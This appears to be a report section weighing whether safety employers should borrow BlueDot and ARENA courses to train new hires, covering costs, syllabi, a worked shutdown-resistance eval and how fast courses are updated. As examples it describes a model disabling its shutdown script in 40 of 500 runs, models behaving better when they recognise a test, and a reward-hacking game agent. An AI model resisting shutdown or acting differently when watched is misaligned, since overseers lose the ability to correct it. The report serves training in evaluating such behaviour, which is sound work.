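Borrowing materials is the cheapest option for the lab, and writing a course from scratch would become cheaper only at 80 hires a year. For the nonprofit, borrowing and using outside courses cost about the same, so the choice may depend on whether BlueDot accepts its hires and whether anyone on its staff has time to teach. Two programmes that taught ARENA's curriculum themselves provide some evidence of how much teaching borrowed materials need.

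### The Finnish bootcamp

*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes how two people, Vili and Dmitrii, ran the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp. Vili was a mathematics doctoral student who had won a place at ARENA's fifth edition, and Dmitrii was a computer science undergraduate. Both had other commitments throughout, which they advise against. Participants studied ARENA's material remotely for five weeks, then met in Finland for a week of research projects.

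The organisers decided to go ahead on 13 May and started on 16 June. They received about 80 applications, interviewed the 25 most promising people for half an hour each and gave them a coding test. They offered places to 13 people, who all accepted, and 12 finished. About half studied full-time and covered all of ARENA's material. Vili met each of the others individually to choose the parts that would help them most, and an employer could do the same for a new hire. The organisers say they would have missed some very talented people if they had insisted on full-time study.

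Accommodation cost €3,500, meals and snacks €3,000, computing €2,000 and small items €800, and the rest of the budget went on travel. An employer whose hires already come to the office would avoid most of these costs. It would still have to pay for computing, which was cheap at about €170 per person. Vili paid for the computing himself during the programme because the grant money hadn't arrived, topping up the account in small amounts. The credit ran out overnight during the project week, and several people lost work that was still running.

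Teaching time is the more useful figure. Vili was available online for three or four hours a day, or roughly 75 to 100 hours over five weeks if he kept to weekdays. He was also there from nine to five during the project week. That makes about 10 to 12 hours for each of the 12 participants, not counting interviews, individual meetings or the study guide he wrote. Participants had found ARENA's material heavy and sometimes lost track of why they were studying a topic, so the guide explained the purpose of each part and warned of common mistakes.

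The organisers say they severely underestimated the workload, and Vili adds that he would probably have pulled out if he had understood it at the start. Much of the trouble came from rushing and from never settling who was responsible for what, both of which an employer could avoid. Some came from working remotely, with participants in time zones up to 16 hours apart. They also moved through the material at different speeds, so they hardly ever programmed in pairs, although ARENA's own programme depends on it. Pairing should be easier for a team in one office, provided enough people start at the same time.

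### TARA

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time programme for people who can't leave a job or a degree to train abroad. Its first edition ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in person every Saturday for 14 weeks and worked in pairs on ARENA's exercises, which TARA used with permission, while one teaching assistant helped remotely. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, 19 of the 21 participants finished. Each participant paid a deposit of AUD 150, and those who completed a project and came to at least ten sessions got AUD 165 back.

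TARA covered about one day of ARENA's material each week. At that pace, the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA spent three weeks on foundations, five on transformers and interpretability, three on evals and three on projects. It left out reinforcement learning, which several participants would have liked to study. They also asked for clearer direction before the start, and some found that a partner with very different skills held them back. TARA hadn't interviewed applicants or tested their coding, and its organisers now think they should consider both. An employer would already know its hires' abilities and could pair them accordingly.

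The first edition cost AUD 18,880, or AUD 899 per participant. TARA puts the cost of one more participant at about AUD 382, so roughly AUD 10,900 of the total was fixed. Most of that was probably the teaching assistant's pay. AIS ANZ, the group that launched the programme, advertised the job in *Apply to be a TA for TARA* at AUD 70 an hour for about ten hours a week, or about AUD 9,800 over 14 weeks.

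The total doesn't include the organisers' labour, because they were volunteers or paid from other grants, or venue hire, because both venues were free. It also leaves out the participants' own time. Someone who came every Saturday and did the average amount of home study before the project phase spent about 140 hours on TARA. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier, an employer paying for that time would spend over $10,000 per person, many times what TARA spent.

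TARA has since grown without using much more teaching time per person. Its founder, Kyriacos, reported that it had accepted about 75 people across six cities for its first round of 2026, and TARA planned for each assistant to guide about 26 participants in two cities. For the second round, *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes* advertised teaching posts at AUD 80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. If group sizes stayed the same, that is seven hours of teaching time per participant, about the same as in 2025.

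The two programmes used seven to twelve hours of a teacher's time per participant, so the ten hours assumed for an employer looks reasonable. But their courses were longer than the one in the example, and both had a teacher who already knew the material. TARA's advert for 2026 required applicants to have completed most or all of ARENA's curriculum. An employer with an ARENA graduate on staff could start quickly, while one without would have to give somebody several weeks to learn the curriculum first. Both programmes also chose keen people from a larger pool of applicants. Even so, TARA's participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 42% on average, so an employer that just sends new hires the link shouldn't expect most of them to finish.

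The cost per hire depends on group size more than the simple formula allows, because a teacher has to be there for the same hours whether the group has four people or twenty. TARA's assistant worked about 140 hours in 2025, or under seven hours for each of the 21 participants. With four participants, the same work would come to 35 hours each, or $5,250 per hire at the mentor's rate assumed earlier. A lab that takes on its forty hires in two large groups could teach them for less than the table suggests. A nonprofit whose four hires start in different months might have to teach each one separately. It would probably do better to put them in a group with new staff from other small employers, several of which already share a building at LISA.

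## What each syllabus prepares a new hire to do

BlueDot's technical course mostly prepares people to explain a risk and the research that might reduce it, while ARENA mostly prepares them to write the code for that research. An employer probably shouldn't use all of the material, since each hour of a hire's time costs money. To choose the useful parts, it has to know what a learner can do after each one.

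### BlueDot's six units

In May 2026, the course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* listed 2.5 to 3.5 hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion for each unit of Technical AI Safety after the first.

BlueDot Impact's course opens with why making AI go well is a technical challenge, then turns to training safer models. Participants study how developers choose training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The *Unit 2* readings then cover scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI work that people can't easily check. A new hire who has done this unit should be able to explain why human feedback becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. One participant's summary of BlueDot Impact's 2025 course also mentions research on how a small amount of poisoned training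 data can affect models of any size.

BlueDot Impact's Unit 3 is the most useful unit for the engineer joining an evals team. In its main part, participants first spend 40 minutes on readings that include *We need a Science of Evals* and *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which is about why models resist shutdown. The engineer faced that question when her model disabled the shutdown script in 40 of 500 runs. Participants then spend an hour on how one AI company tests its models, choosing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Anthropic option covers the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and the system cards for two of its models. Developers report their safety tests in system cards, so reading them is good practice for someone who will soon help write or comment on one.

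Unit 4 covers interpretability. Participants spend 35 minutes on the general idea and two hours on "Interpretability in practice", half of it reading. They read about probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity, and about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. Afterwards, participants should be able to say what a probe could detect and why someone might distrust it, but reading alone doesn't prepare them to train one. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* lists ARENA's transformer chapter as an optional resource for further study.

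BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* covers what to do if training doesn't make models safe. Its readings cover AI-enabled coups, pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure and the gradual loss of human influence. In a 50-minute part, "Break the kill chain", participants look for ways to interrupt the series of steps that leads to a disaster. This helps them choose what to test. A team worried about pandemics could test whether a model helps with the step that most would-be attackers fail at, since help with a step that anyone can manage adds little danger.

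In the last unit, participants choose a focus, write a one-page plan and look at jobs and fellowships to apply for. A new hire already has a job, so an employer could drop most of this and save nearly three hours of preparation. That time would be better spent reading the team's own research plans.

In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the course provided "at least a working map" of research directions, threat models and approaches to evals, and prompted a project on interpretability. This overview makes meetings much easier for a new hire to follow, but they still have to learn to do the work.

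### A discussion task

BlueDot's discussions can include structured tasks as well as opinions on the reading. For example, BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), which BlueDot has since replaced, includes a 40-minute task on misalignment.

Before the session, each participant researches a case in which an AI system did something its designers didn't want. They also learn the terms "outer misalignment", which means the designers rewarded the wrong thing, and "inner misalignment", which means the reward was right but the system learned a different goal. For example, a participant might study a system that learned to play a racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it went in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

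The facilitator explains the task for two minutes, then pairs people who have studied different cases. Amal has seven minutes to teach Ben her case without looking at her notes. Ben asks questions until he can explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and which kind of misalignment this was and why. They then swap roles for another seven minutes. Back in the main group, the facilitator picks two to four people to present the case they just learned, which takes up to 21 minutes. If Ben is picked, he should say that Amal's racing system was outer misalignment, because it did exactly what its designers rewarded.

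The task prepares people well for reading transcripts. The engineer on the evals team has to answer the same three questions about her 40 runs: what the model should have done, what it did, and what best explains the difference. Repeating the explanation to a group also quickly shows whether Ben has understood it.

BlueDot Impact's two-hour Zoom sessions don't work if participants arrive without a case to teach. A facilitator writing for BlueDot in August 2026 used to let unprepared participants listen in silence, but found that this was still disruptive and that they often came unprepared again, so the facilitator now asks them to reschedule. An employer that sends a hire on the course should therefore give them time for the reading as well as the sessions.

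### ARENA's five chapters

ARENA's surveys give a good idea of what it expects people to learn, because participants report their confidence in particular tasks. In the eighth edition, ARENA asked participants whether they could build a one-layer transformer, identify a circuit inside a model, build two kinds of reinforcement learning agent, implement RLHF, design an eval and build an agent from a language model.

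The fundamentals chapter teaches PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, and the methods that adjust a network to reduce its errors. It also teaches participants to use Weights & Biases, a tool for tracking experiments. Afterward, they should be able to train a small network and find out why it isn't learning. An evals engineer who only prompts finished models could skip much of this chapter at first.

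The chapter on transformers and interpretability begins with "Transformers from Scratch", where learners write the parts of a small language model, train it and use it to produce text. The central part is attention, which lets the model draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. The learner's code scores each pair of positions, blocks the scores that would let the model look ahead, and turns the rest into weights. In later exercises, learners work with models that are already trained. They train probes, change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and use sparse autoencoders to break that activity into pieces that people may find easier to interpret. Some participants in the eighth edition covered only about half of the planned material that week, so completing the programme doesn't mean someone has practised everything in the syllabus.

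In the reinforcement learning chapter, learners train agents in simple simulated environments and then apply the same ideas to language models through RLHF. They train the agents with deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and proximal policy optimisation, which improves the agent's behaviour in small steps. The chapter is essential for someone joining a team that trains models, but for someone who tests them, it mainly helps explain why training might have produced a strange behaviour.

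The evals chapter starts with threat models and ends with working agents. It also introduces AI control, a set of methods for preventing a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to.

Alignment Science, the newest chapter, is closest to current research on how models behave. ARENA lists five sets:

- Emergent Misalignment, on how training a model on something narrow and harmful can make it misbehave more widely
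- Science of Misalignment, which includes the shutdown experiment
- Interpreting Reasoning Models
- LLM Psychology & Thought Anchors
- Investigator Agents, on using one model to look for bad behaviour in another

An employer can assign these without the rest of the curriculum. *New ARENA material* recommends "Transformers from Scratch" as preparation for all of them and the introduction to interpretability for some, but says there are no other dependencies. The engineer could do the transformer set, the five evals sets and Science of Misalignment in seven or eight days, at about a day for each set and up to two for the last. That is 56 to 64 hours, so she would have to drop two or three sets to fit the 40 hours allowed in the earlier cost example. She could reasonably leave AI control for later, unless her team works on it.

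### Building a small eval

In ARENA's evals chapter, learners build a multiple-choice benchmark on a subject they choose, such as shutdown resistance, and run it with Inspect before moving on to agents.

She starts with a threat model, which is that an AI that resists shutdown could keep running after people have found a fault in it. She therefore wants to measure how often a model prefers finishing a task to stopping when told. She writes a few questions by hand, each with one answer that shows this tendency and one that doesn't. For example, an operator asks the model to stop halfway through a report, and it has to choose between stopping and finishing the report first.

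She can't learn much from five questions, so she writes code that sends them to a language model as examples and asks for more in the same format. Many of the new questions will be poor because they repeat an earlier one or make the right answer obvious. She has a model grade them, checks a sample of the grades herself, and removes the bad questions.

She then sets up the eval in Inspect, which divides it into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions and target answers. The solver determines how the model tackles each question, for example by answering straight away or by reasoning first. The scorer compares the model's answer with the target. She can now run the same questions on several models, or change the solver and see whether the results change.

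A multiple-choice eval only measures a model's stated behavior, which may differ from its actual behavior, so the next exercises are about agents. In one, the agent plays a game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. The learner writes a loop that shows the model the current article, lets it choose a link, moves to the new article and adds the result to the conversation. She then improves the scaffolding, which is the code and instructions around the model, and checks whether the agent reaches the target more often.

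That last step matters a lot in evals of dangerous capabilities. If the agent fails because it forgets which pages it has visited, a better way of keeping notes may fix the problem. An engineer who has seen a score jump after such a small change will be slower to report that a model can't do something.

BlueDot's participants cover many of the same ideas in under five hours of preparation and discussion. They would know why an eval can underestimate what a model can do, but they wouldn't have had to fix such an eval.

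### What each course takes for granted

The conceptual course has never been presented as engineering training. Ngo's archived curriculum states that it doesn't aim to teach practical programming or machine learning skills, and directs people who mainly want those to other courses. BlueDot kept this limit in its later course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*. The course page advises people looking for general programming or machine learning lessons against taking it, and adds that such skills are not strict prerequisites.

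Some of Ngo's exercises come close to designing an experiment. In one, learners describe what it would look like for a language model such as GPT-3 to have learned a goal that leads to bad behaviour in new situations, and how someone might test for this. A thoughtful answer would be the beginning of an eval, but a learner could write it without knowing how to run a test, and might not notice if the proposed test was impossible to carry out.

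BlueDot Impact doesn't expect people to bring the skills ARENA teaches to its discussions, but it does expect them to have or get such skills before they contribute to research as engineers. Its later *Technical AI Safety Project* is for people who can already code, and BlueDot says its technical course should make someone a strong candidate for programmes including ARENA.

ARENA relies more directly on participants' earlier conceptual preparation. The programme isn't entry-level, and it selects people already seriously engaged with safety. ARENA advertises through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list so that most applicants have some familiarity with the field. Its exercises teach threat modelling, but to participants who mostly already know why they are taking the course.

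An employer that takes ARENA's exercises from GitHub gets them without ARENA's selection of participants. The engineer from the payments company could finish the evals chapter and still not know which results should worry people, so she should do some of BlueDot's reading first, at least the units on detecting danger and minimising harm.

A hire from a policy job or a philosophy degree might finish BlueDot's course in only a few days, but ARENA's exercises require good Python, and neither programme teaches programming from scratch. They may not need to learn it for a role that involves no code, though for a research role they would need months of preparation before ARENA was useful.

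### The engineer's first three months

The table lists tasks the engineer on the evals team might have to do in her first three months, grouped by the course that would prepare her for them. The tasks are only examples, since every team divides its work differently.

| | BlueDot | ARENA | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Follow team discussions about threat models and other research agendas | Run an existing eval in Inspect and change its solver | Explain what a shutdown test is for | Find her way around the internal code, reserve time on the compute systems and follow the security rules |
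| Month 2 | Compare a result with a developer's safety policy and system card | Generate a set of questions and build an agent | Suggest different explanations for the 40 runs | Run large experiments within budget and fix problems in tools that only the team uses |
| Month 3 | Explain to a colleague in policy which route to harm the result concerns | Reword the scenario, run it again and compare the transcripts | Describe what the result means for the threat model | Choose the next research question and judge whether the eval is sound enough to publish |

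After both courses, the engineer could probably do useful work in her first month if someone gave her a well-defined task. Much of the "neither" column is firm-specific training. No outside course could teach her how this employer names its files, which machines she may use, or whether she may show a friend at another lab a transcript from an unreleased model. She needs to know the security rules before she handles any sensitive material, so they should come before the courses.

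Choosing a research question is a more general skill, but it takes longer to learn than either course lasts. In a guide for software engineers who have finished its technical course, BlueDot Impact says good research taste takes months to develop and advises readers not to worry too much about making a new contribution in a first project.

Both courses introduce how to judge whether an eval is sound, but this skill is still in the last column. BlueDot assigns reading on the need for a science of evals, and ARENA has the engineer build an eval. Some ARENA participants still wanted clearer guidance on what makes an eval strong or weak, including baselines and statistics.

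The statistics are the easier part. If *p* is the share of runs in which the model disables the script and *n* is the number of runs, the standard error of that share is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 40 cases in 500 runs, *p* is 8% and the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6% to 10.4%. Suppose she rewords the instructions to make clear that shutdown takes priority, and the model now disables the script in 10 of 500 runs, or 2%. The difference of six points is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. If she had done only 50 runs with each wording and found four cases with the first and one with the second, the percentages would be the same, but the difference would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, and she would need more runs before concluding anything.

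Interpreting the drop is harder. It suggests that ambiguous instructions caused most of the behaviour, but the new wording might also have made the scenario look more like a test, and models may behave better when they recognise one. The remaining 2% might be a real tendency or a handful of runs in which the model misread a file name. She also has to decide whether a model given a made-up task list behaves much like one with real work to do, and she can't settle any of these questions by doing more runs.

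She also could not settle them by looking up an agreed standard. *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*, written after taking the relevant unit, compares AI evals to cryptography in the early 1980s, which had plenty of techniques but no shared definition of soundness. The comparison may be a little harsh, since the usual rules of experimental design still apply. But the lack of an agreed standard is a good reason for a senior colleague to review the engineer's first few evals, whatever courses she has taken.

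Short projects can fill part of the gap between the courses and the job. BlueDot's guide for engineers suggests three, each taking 20 to 40 hours. Someone can fix open issues in a tool that safety researchers use, replicate a published finding and add a small change, or repair the code for a paper that is hard to run. The guide mentions Anthony Duong, who spent a few weekends contributing fixes to TransformerLens, an interpretability library. Repairing someone else's code is much more like the second-month work in the table than an exercise with automatic tests is. Better still, an employer could have a new hire repair one of its own old experiments, which would also help them learn the internal code.

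### When models write most of the code

ARENA's exercises involve writing a lot of code by hand, which engineers at some employers no longer spend their days doing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own figure about a product it sells. It doesn't measure who decided what to build or checked that the code worked, and a small nonprofit's figure could be quite different. Even so, an engineer who joins a safety team now should expect to spend much of her time telling models what to write and reading what they produce.

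This gives employers a reason to skip many of the exercises. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier, a day spent writing attention by hand costs $600. A new hire could spend that day on work closer to the job, having a model build a first version of an eval, then running it and reading a hundred transcripts. Even without AI, few engineers would write proximal policy optimisation from scratch at work, because libraries already provide it. Automatic tests are also less useful to employers now, because a coding model can probably pass most of them, so a completed exercise set no longer shows that the person who handed it in understood it.

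When ARENA turns research into exercises, the designer identifies the ideas needed to write each piece of code and tries to make exercises that test one idea at a time. Learners discover their misunderstandings by writing the code themselves. If a model does the exercise for them, they get a working transformer but learn very little about what they misunderstood.

A new hire will need to understand the code when she checks a model's work, because mistakes in this field often produce believable numbers instead of error messages. For example, if the attention code doesn't block later positions, a language model has access to the word it is supposed to predict, and its training results look extremely good. A new hire who has written the line that blocks those positions will be suspicious of such results.

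An eval can also give a wrong result when its code runs without errors. Suppose a model writes the scorer for the shutdown test, and the scorer counts every run in which the agent opened the shutdown script. It counts 40 of 500 runs, so the team is about to report a rate of 8%. In 25 of those 40 runs, though, the agent only read the script, so the true rate is 15 in 500, or 3%. The engineer would find the mistake by reading a few transcripts beside their scores, but she is more likely to think of doing so if she has written a scorer and seen how many odd cases it has to handle.

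Safety teams have a further reason to keep this ability. If an engineer relies on a model to write the test, run it and summarise the results, and she is testing that same model or a closely related one, she has no independent check on it. A different developer's model might share some of the same weaknesses, so somebody on the team has to be able to read the scorer and say whether it measures the right thing.

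These arguments are plausible, but ARENA's surveys can't test them. The surveys compare participants' confidence before and after the programme, but don't compare people who wrote the code themselves with people who had a model write it. It is quite possible to learn to spot a bad scorer by reviewing twenty of them without ever writing one.

A sensible compromise is for the engineer to write by hand what she will most often have to check. On an evals team, that probably means one small transformer and one complete eval, including the scorer, which would take two or three days. She could do the remaining exercises with a coding agent, as she would at work, and explain each result to a colleague without the agent's help. Her mentor could then give her an eval with several deliberate faults, such as a scorer that counts the wrong thing, a missing baseline and a set of near-identical questions,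 and see how many she finds. The mentor could reuse this eval with every new hire.

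## How quickly the courses are revised

An employer that uses either course has to teach newer work itself until the course covers it. For example, an engineer who joined an evals team in January 2026 couldn't have done ARENA's exercises on shutdown resistance beforehand, because ARENA didn't put them online until about 1 March. The revision lag is the time between a method's first publication and its appearance in a course. For AI control, which both courses now cover, it was a few months at BlueDot and two and a half years at ARENA.

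### BlueDot's alignment course since 2021

Ngo wrote the first version of the curriculum in 2021 and was still maintaining it in late 2022. The archived copy from that time has eight weeks of readings, starting with an optional introduction to machine learning, and a project at the end. Of the 14 core readings in the weeks on AGI, misalignment and threat models, four came out in 2022 and five before 2020, the oldest in 2012. Four of the five readings in the week on AGI had been in an earlier version, and the fifth was a 2022 essay on how larger machine learning systems can behave in ways that are hard to predict. Arguments about why AI might be dangerous can stay useful for a decade, so this part of the course needed few changes.

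Ngo put material closer to current research into a separate follow-up course. *Alignment 201 curriculum* (Ngo, 2022) was for people who had read the first curriculum and taken courses on deep learning and reinforcement learning. It aimed to teach them enough to understand discussions at the frontier of the field.

BlueDot ran a revised version of the introductory course in early 2023. According to a participant's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, two weeks covered scalable oversight, one on breaking tasks into smaller parts and one on adversarial techniques. BlueDot didn't run the alignment course again for a year, although other groups were using the curriculum. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) put it first in a list of AI safety curricula that October. Anyone who borrowed it then was probably using readings chosen before GPT-4 came out.

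When the course returned in March 2024, BlueDot asked participants to rate each reading out of five. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 91% of the core readings averaged more than 4. BlueDot removed one of the four least popular, an article about the chip maker Nvidia, and asked publicly for a better introduction to mechanistic interpretability. It had looked for replacements for the others but found nothing better that taught the same points. BlueDot wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight because it thought there was no good alternative.

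Ratings are a good way to find dull or confusing readings but not outdated ones, because newcomers are the least likely to notice that a reading is out of date. The optional readings may be more likely to become outdated. Few of them had more than 20 readers, and Jones concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core list. An employer should check the date of an optional reading before assigning it.

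The next round started three months later. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates*, it had a new session on robustness (making models hard to trick into misbehaving), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from them) and AI control. BlueDot, which had a staff of five at the time, also dropped the introductory week on machine learning, replaced some readings to reflect progress since the last round, and planned to keep making changes from week to week.

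The new session made the course a week longer. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67% of participants attended session 8, down from 71% in March, and suspects the extra week caused the drop. The share who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%, so the longer course doesn't seem to have discouraged participants altogether.

BlueDot rebuilt its courses in 2025. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a Monday-to-Friday version, had its final round that February. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of its reasoning model o3 convinced staff that their courses weren't comprehensive enough. They interviewed more than 50 experts and planned new courses around five layers of defence: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models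 can do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to a world with AGI. The new courses were due to start in late 2025, about a year after o3 was announced, and to roll out over the following year. BlueDot can replace a reading within weeks, but restructuring its courses takes much longer.

The governance course has also shrunk, apparently from 12 weeks to five. In 2024 most BlueDot courses had eight discussion sessions, and the governance course also had a project phase. If that phase lasted four weeks, as it did in the alignment course, the course took 12 weeks. In July 2026 BlueDot listed Frontier AI Governance at 25 hours, which is five weeks at its usual part-time pace. Dropping the project would explain four of the seven lost weeks, and the other three would have to come from cutting readings and discussions. Employers that last looked at the governance course in 2024 should check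 that the course still covers the topics they care about.

### ARENA's chapters since 2023

McDougall and O'Rourke describe four chapters in ARENA's 2023 programme: five days on prerequisites, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning, and four on training at scale (running large training jobs across many processors). There was no chapter on evals. Participants rated the last two chapters lowest, and the organisers decided to break up the training-at-scale chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere.

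McDougall and O'Rourke already wanted to add evals, scalable oversight and adversarial attacks, but decided to offer them in the third edition only as options for the final project. They wanted to work with experts on these subjects first, and they worried that good teaching material on any of them could help people make AI more capable.

By the fifth edition, in 2025, evals was one of the three main subjects in ARENA's surveys, alongside interpretability and reinforcement learning. The seventh edition, in January 2026, had almost exactly the same structure as the sixth. Soon afterwards, ARENA made what it calls its biggest expansion ever, adding the five sets in the Alignment Science chapter and three interpretability sets on linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. Each set takes one to two days, so the eight sets contain eight to 16 days of work.

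The programme didn't get longer. Participants in June 2026 still had one week each for interpretability, reinforcement learning and evals, so they could do only some of the exercises. Much of the 2023 material remained, including the main exercises on transformers and reinforcement learning. Its age doesn't matter much, because an engineer who has never trained a neural network needs most of it before she can use the newer methods.

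### The lag for five topics

The five topics in the table below are recent additions to ARENA. Emergent misalignment and AI control are discussed earlier in this report. Attribution graphs trace which parts of a model's internal activity led to an answer. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by checking that the model's code passes a set of tests.

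| Topic | First prominent paper | ARENA exercises | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | March 2026 | 3 |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | March 2026 | 12 |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | March 2026 | 13 |
| RLVR | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 |
| AI control | December 2023 | June 2026 | 30 |

These lags are differences between calendar months, so each could be off by up to a month. The March date is when the exercises were due to be added to ARENA's main collection on GitHub, and the June date is when ARENA first taught the topic in London. London participants also had to wait until June for the first three topics, so for them each of those lags was three months longer. The median lag is 13 months, but this makes ARENA look faster than it is, because the table leaves out every topic it hasn't added yet.

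The lag also depends on which paper is counted as the first. The name RLVR appeared in November 2024, in a paper from the Allen Institute for AI. Many people learned of the method from DeepSeek's R1 paper two months later, and counting from then would give a lag of 17 months. For emergent misalignment, *New ARENA material* says the exercises mostly follow later work by Soligo and Turner, who trained smaller models to show the same behaviour, so learners are studying newer work than the table suggests.

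Activation oracles probably reached ARENA quickly because their developers published a demonstration notebook, which the exercises follow closely. ARENA added a section on comparing models and another in which learners build their own function for questioning the oracle. Attribution graphs involved more work. Learners write all the code themselves, including the part that removes unimportant connections from the graph, before using the public software library for the same job.

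The final project lets participants study a topic long before ARENA has exercises on it. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a project from ARENA's last week that replicated and extended the emergent misalignment result. It was posted in June 2025, four months after the original paper on emergent misalignment and about eight months before ARENA's exercises came out. The project page of the same name (2025) also reports a possible remedy. Further training on optimistic opinions about humanity's future with AI returned the misaligned models to their original level of alignment. A new hire could do a project like this at work, with a colleague in place of ARENA's teaching assistants.

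Participants in BlueDot's alignment course could discuss AI control about two years before anyone at ARENA did exercises on it. BlueDot included the topic in the governance week of the course that started in March 2024, three months after the first prominent paper on it, and in the new session by that summer.

### What participants still want

After the eighth edition, participants most often asked ARENA to add agentic coding workflows (working with AI agents that write and run code), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and scalable oversight, and to cover AI control in more depth. They also asked for material on model organisms, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), debate between AI systems, and evals inspired by cognitive science.

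Scalable oversight had been on the organisers' list since September 2023, so this gap had lasted 33 months by the time the eighth edition ended. BlueDot's technical course covers scalable oversight and red teaming, but it gives a new hire only the ideas, not the practice. ARENA has at least updated its advice on working with AI. It used to tell learners not to use coding assistants, but *New ARENA material* leans towards letting more people use language models to get through the exercises faster and choose only some to complete themselves. Employers would probably still do better to teach agentic coding themselves, because they know which agents their staff use and what staff may give those agents access to.

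One participant in the eighth edition asked whether ARENA should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. However, the interpretability week was also the most popular, with nine of 26 participants naming it as their favourite part of the curriculum. In 2023, when interpretability took up eight of the 24 taught days, McDougall and O'Rourke wrote that the course could be a lot more balanced. By August 2026, the chapter on transformers and interpretability had 12 of the website's 33 exercise sets. Days and exercise sets aren't the same measure, but interpretability's share doesn't seem to have fallen.

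Popularity isn't a good guide for an employer, because the chapter the engineer needs most is evals, which only one participant in the eighth edition chose as their favourite. Several participants said its exercises were less polished than those in earlier weeks.

### Why exercises take longer to update

Adding a paper to a reading list means reading it, comparing it with the alternatives and deciding how it fits the discussion. An exercise set on the same paper also needs working code, explanations and automatic tests. *New ARENA material* lists some of the problems that learners avoid by using tested notebooks, such as broken imports, outdated libraries and models that are no longer available. Whoever writes the exercises also has to think about how the research can go wrong. In the set on emergent misalignment, for example, learners have to work out why an experiment fails. A language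 model can turn a paper into code quickly, but designing a failed experiment that learners can learn from takes someone who understands the method well.

ARENA depends on a few such people. McDougall wrote the whole Alignment Science chapter, David Quarel, who was also the head teaching assistant, wrote the RLVR material, and James Hindmarch, who runs the programme, wrote the exercises on AI control. When McDougall released the new exercises, he said he wouldn't be working on more in the short to medium term. He wanted to see a set on model organisms and invited others to write it, but participants in the next edition were still asking for one.

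After its seventh edition, ARENA said it hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026. It isn't clear whether ARENA did. Web searches turn up no job advert or announcement of a hire. In its account of the eighth edition, ARENA names the staff and the people who wrote the new material but doesn't mention a content developer. It says only that the organisers will weigh participants' requests against their existing commitments.

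BlueDot has had a similar problem. Ngo maintained the original curriculum while working elsewhere, and Jones, who led the revisions in 2024, now works on safety at Anthropic. Safety employers want to hire people who know the field well enough to update a course. Hiring one of them may slow revisions to a course that the employer's other new staff could have used.

ARENA used to host its exercises on Streamlit, a tool for building simple web pages, and other programmes have linked to those pages. The pages will stay online so that the links keep working, but ARENA no longer updates them. An employer whose onboarding page still links to Streamlit will therefore be giving new hires the old exercises, and may not notice because the links still work. The new learning site builds its pages directly from the files on GitHub, and learners can load a topic into an AI assistant and ask questions about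 it. ARENA also plans to add user accounts and progress trackers, which could help a manager see how far a new hire has got.

BlueDot Impact merged its course websites. Its *Course website consolidation* explains that staff wanted to improve the courses rather than copy changes from one site to another. Past participants kept access to their materials.

### Keeping a borrowed course current

An internal course can be more current than both programmes because it can include work the employer hasn't published. The engineer could read last month's transcripts from an unreleased model instead of waiting for a paper and then for exercises based on it. But an internal course also goes out of date, possibly faster than an outside one if nobody is responsible for updating it. On 14 February 2025, Vika and Shah, who work on Google DeepMind's alignment team, announced a course for students, researchers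 and professionals in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*. The first prominent papers on emergent misalignment, attribution graphs and activation oracles all came out after that date, so the course can't have covered them at its launch and someone on the team would have had to add them later.

A small organisation can keep running its own version of a course without rewriting it each time. MAIA, an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a new edition of its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) each term. Between the spring and summer editions, MAIA retitled the unit on AI trends but kept the same descriptions for that unit and the ones on either side of it. The readings may have changed more.

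An employer that borrows materials should first choose one version, so that everyone who starts together does the same course. This is easy with ARENA, because GitHub gives every saved state of a project its own identifier. The employer can record the identifier, keep a copy of the files and note which versions of the software libraries they need. In the last week of February 2026, the new exercises were available only on a separate branch of the project, so two hires who each downloaded "the latest ARENA" could have got different courses. Some exercises also call commercial models, which the employer can't preserve because their developers eventually withdraw them, so somebody should run each exercise shortly before the new hires need it.

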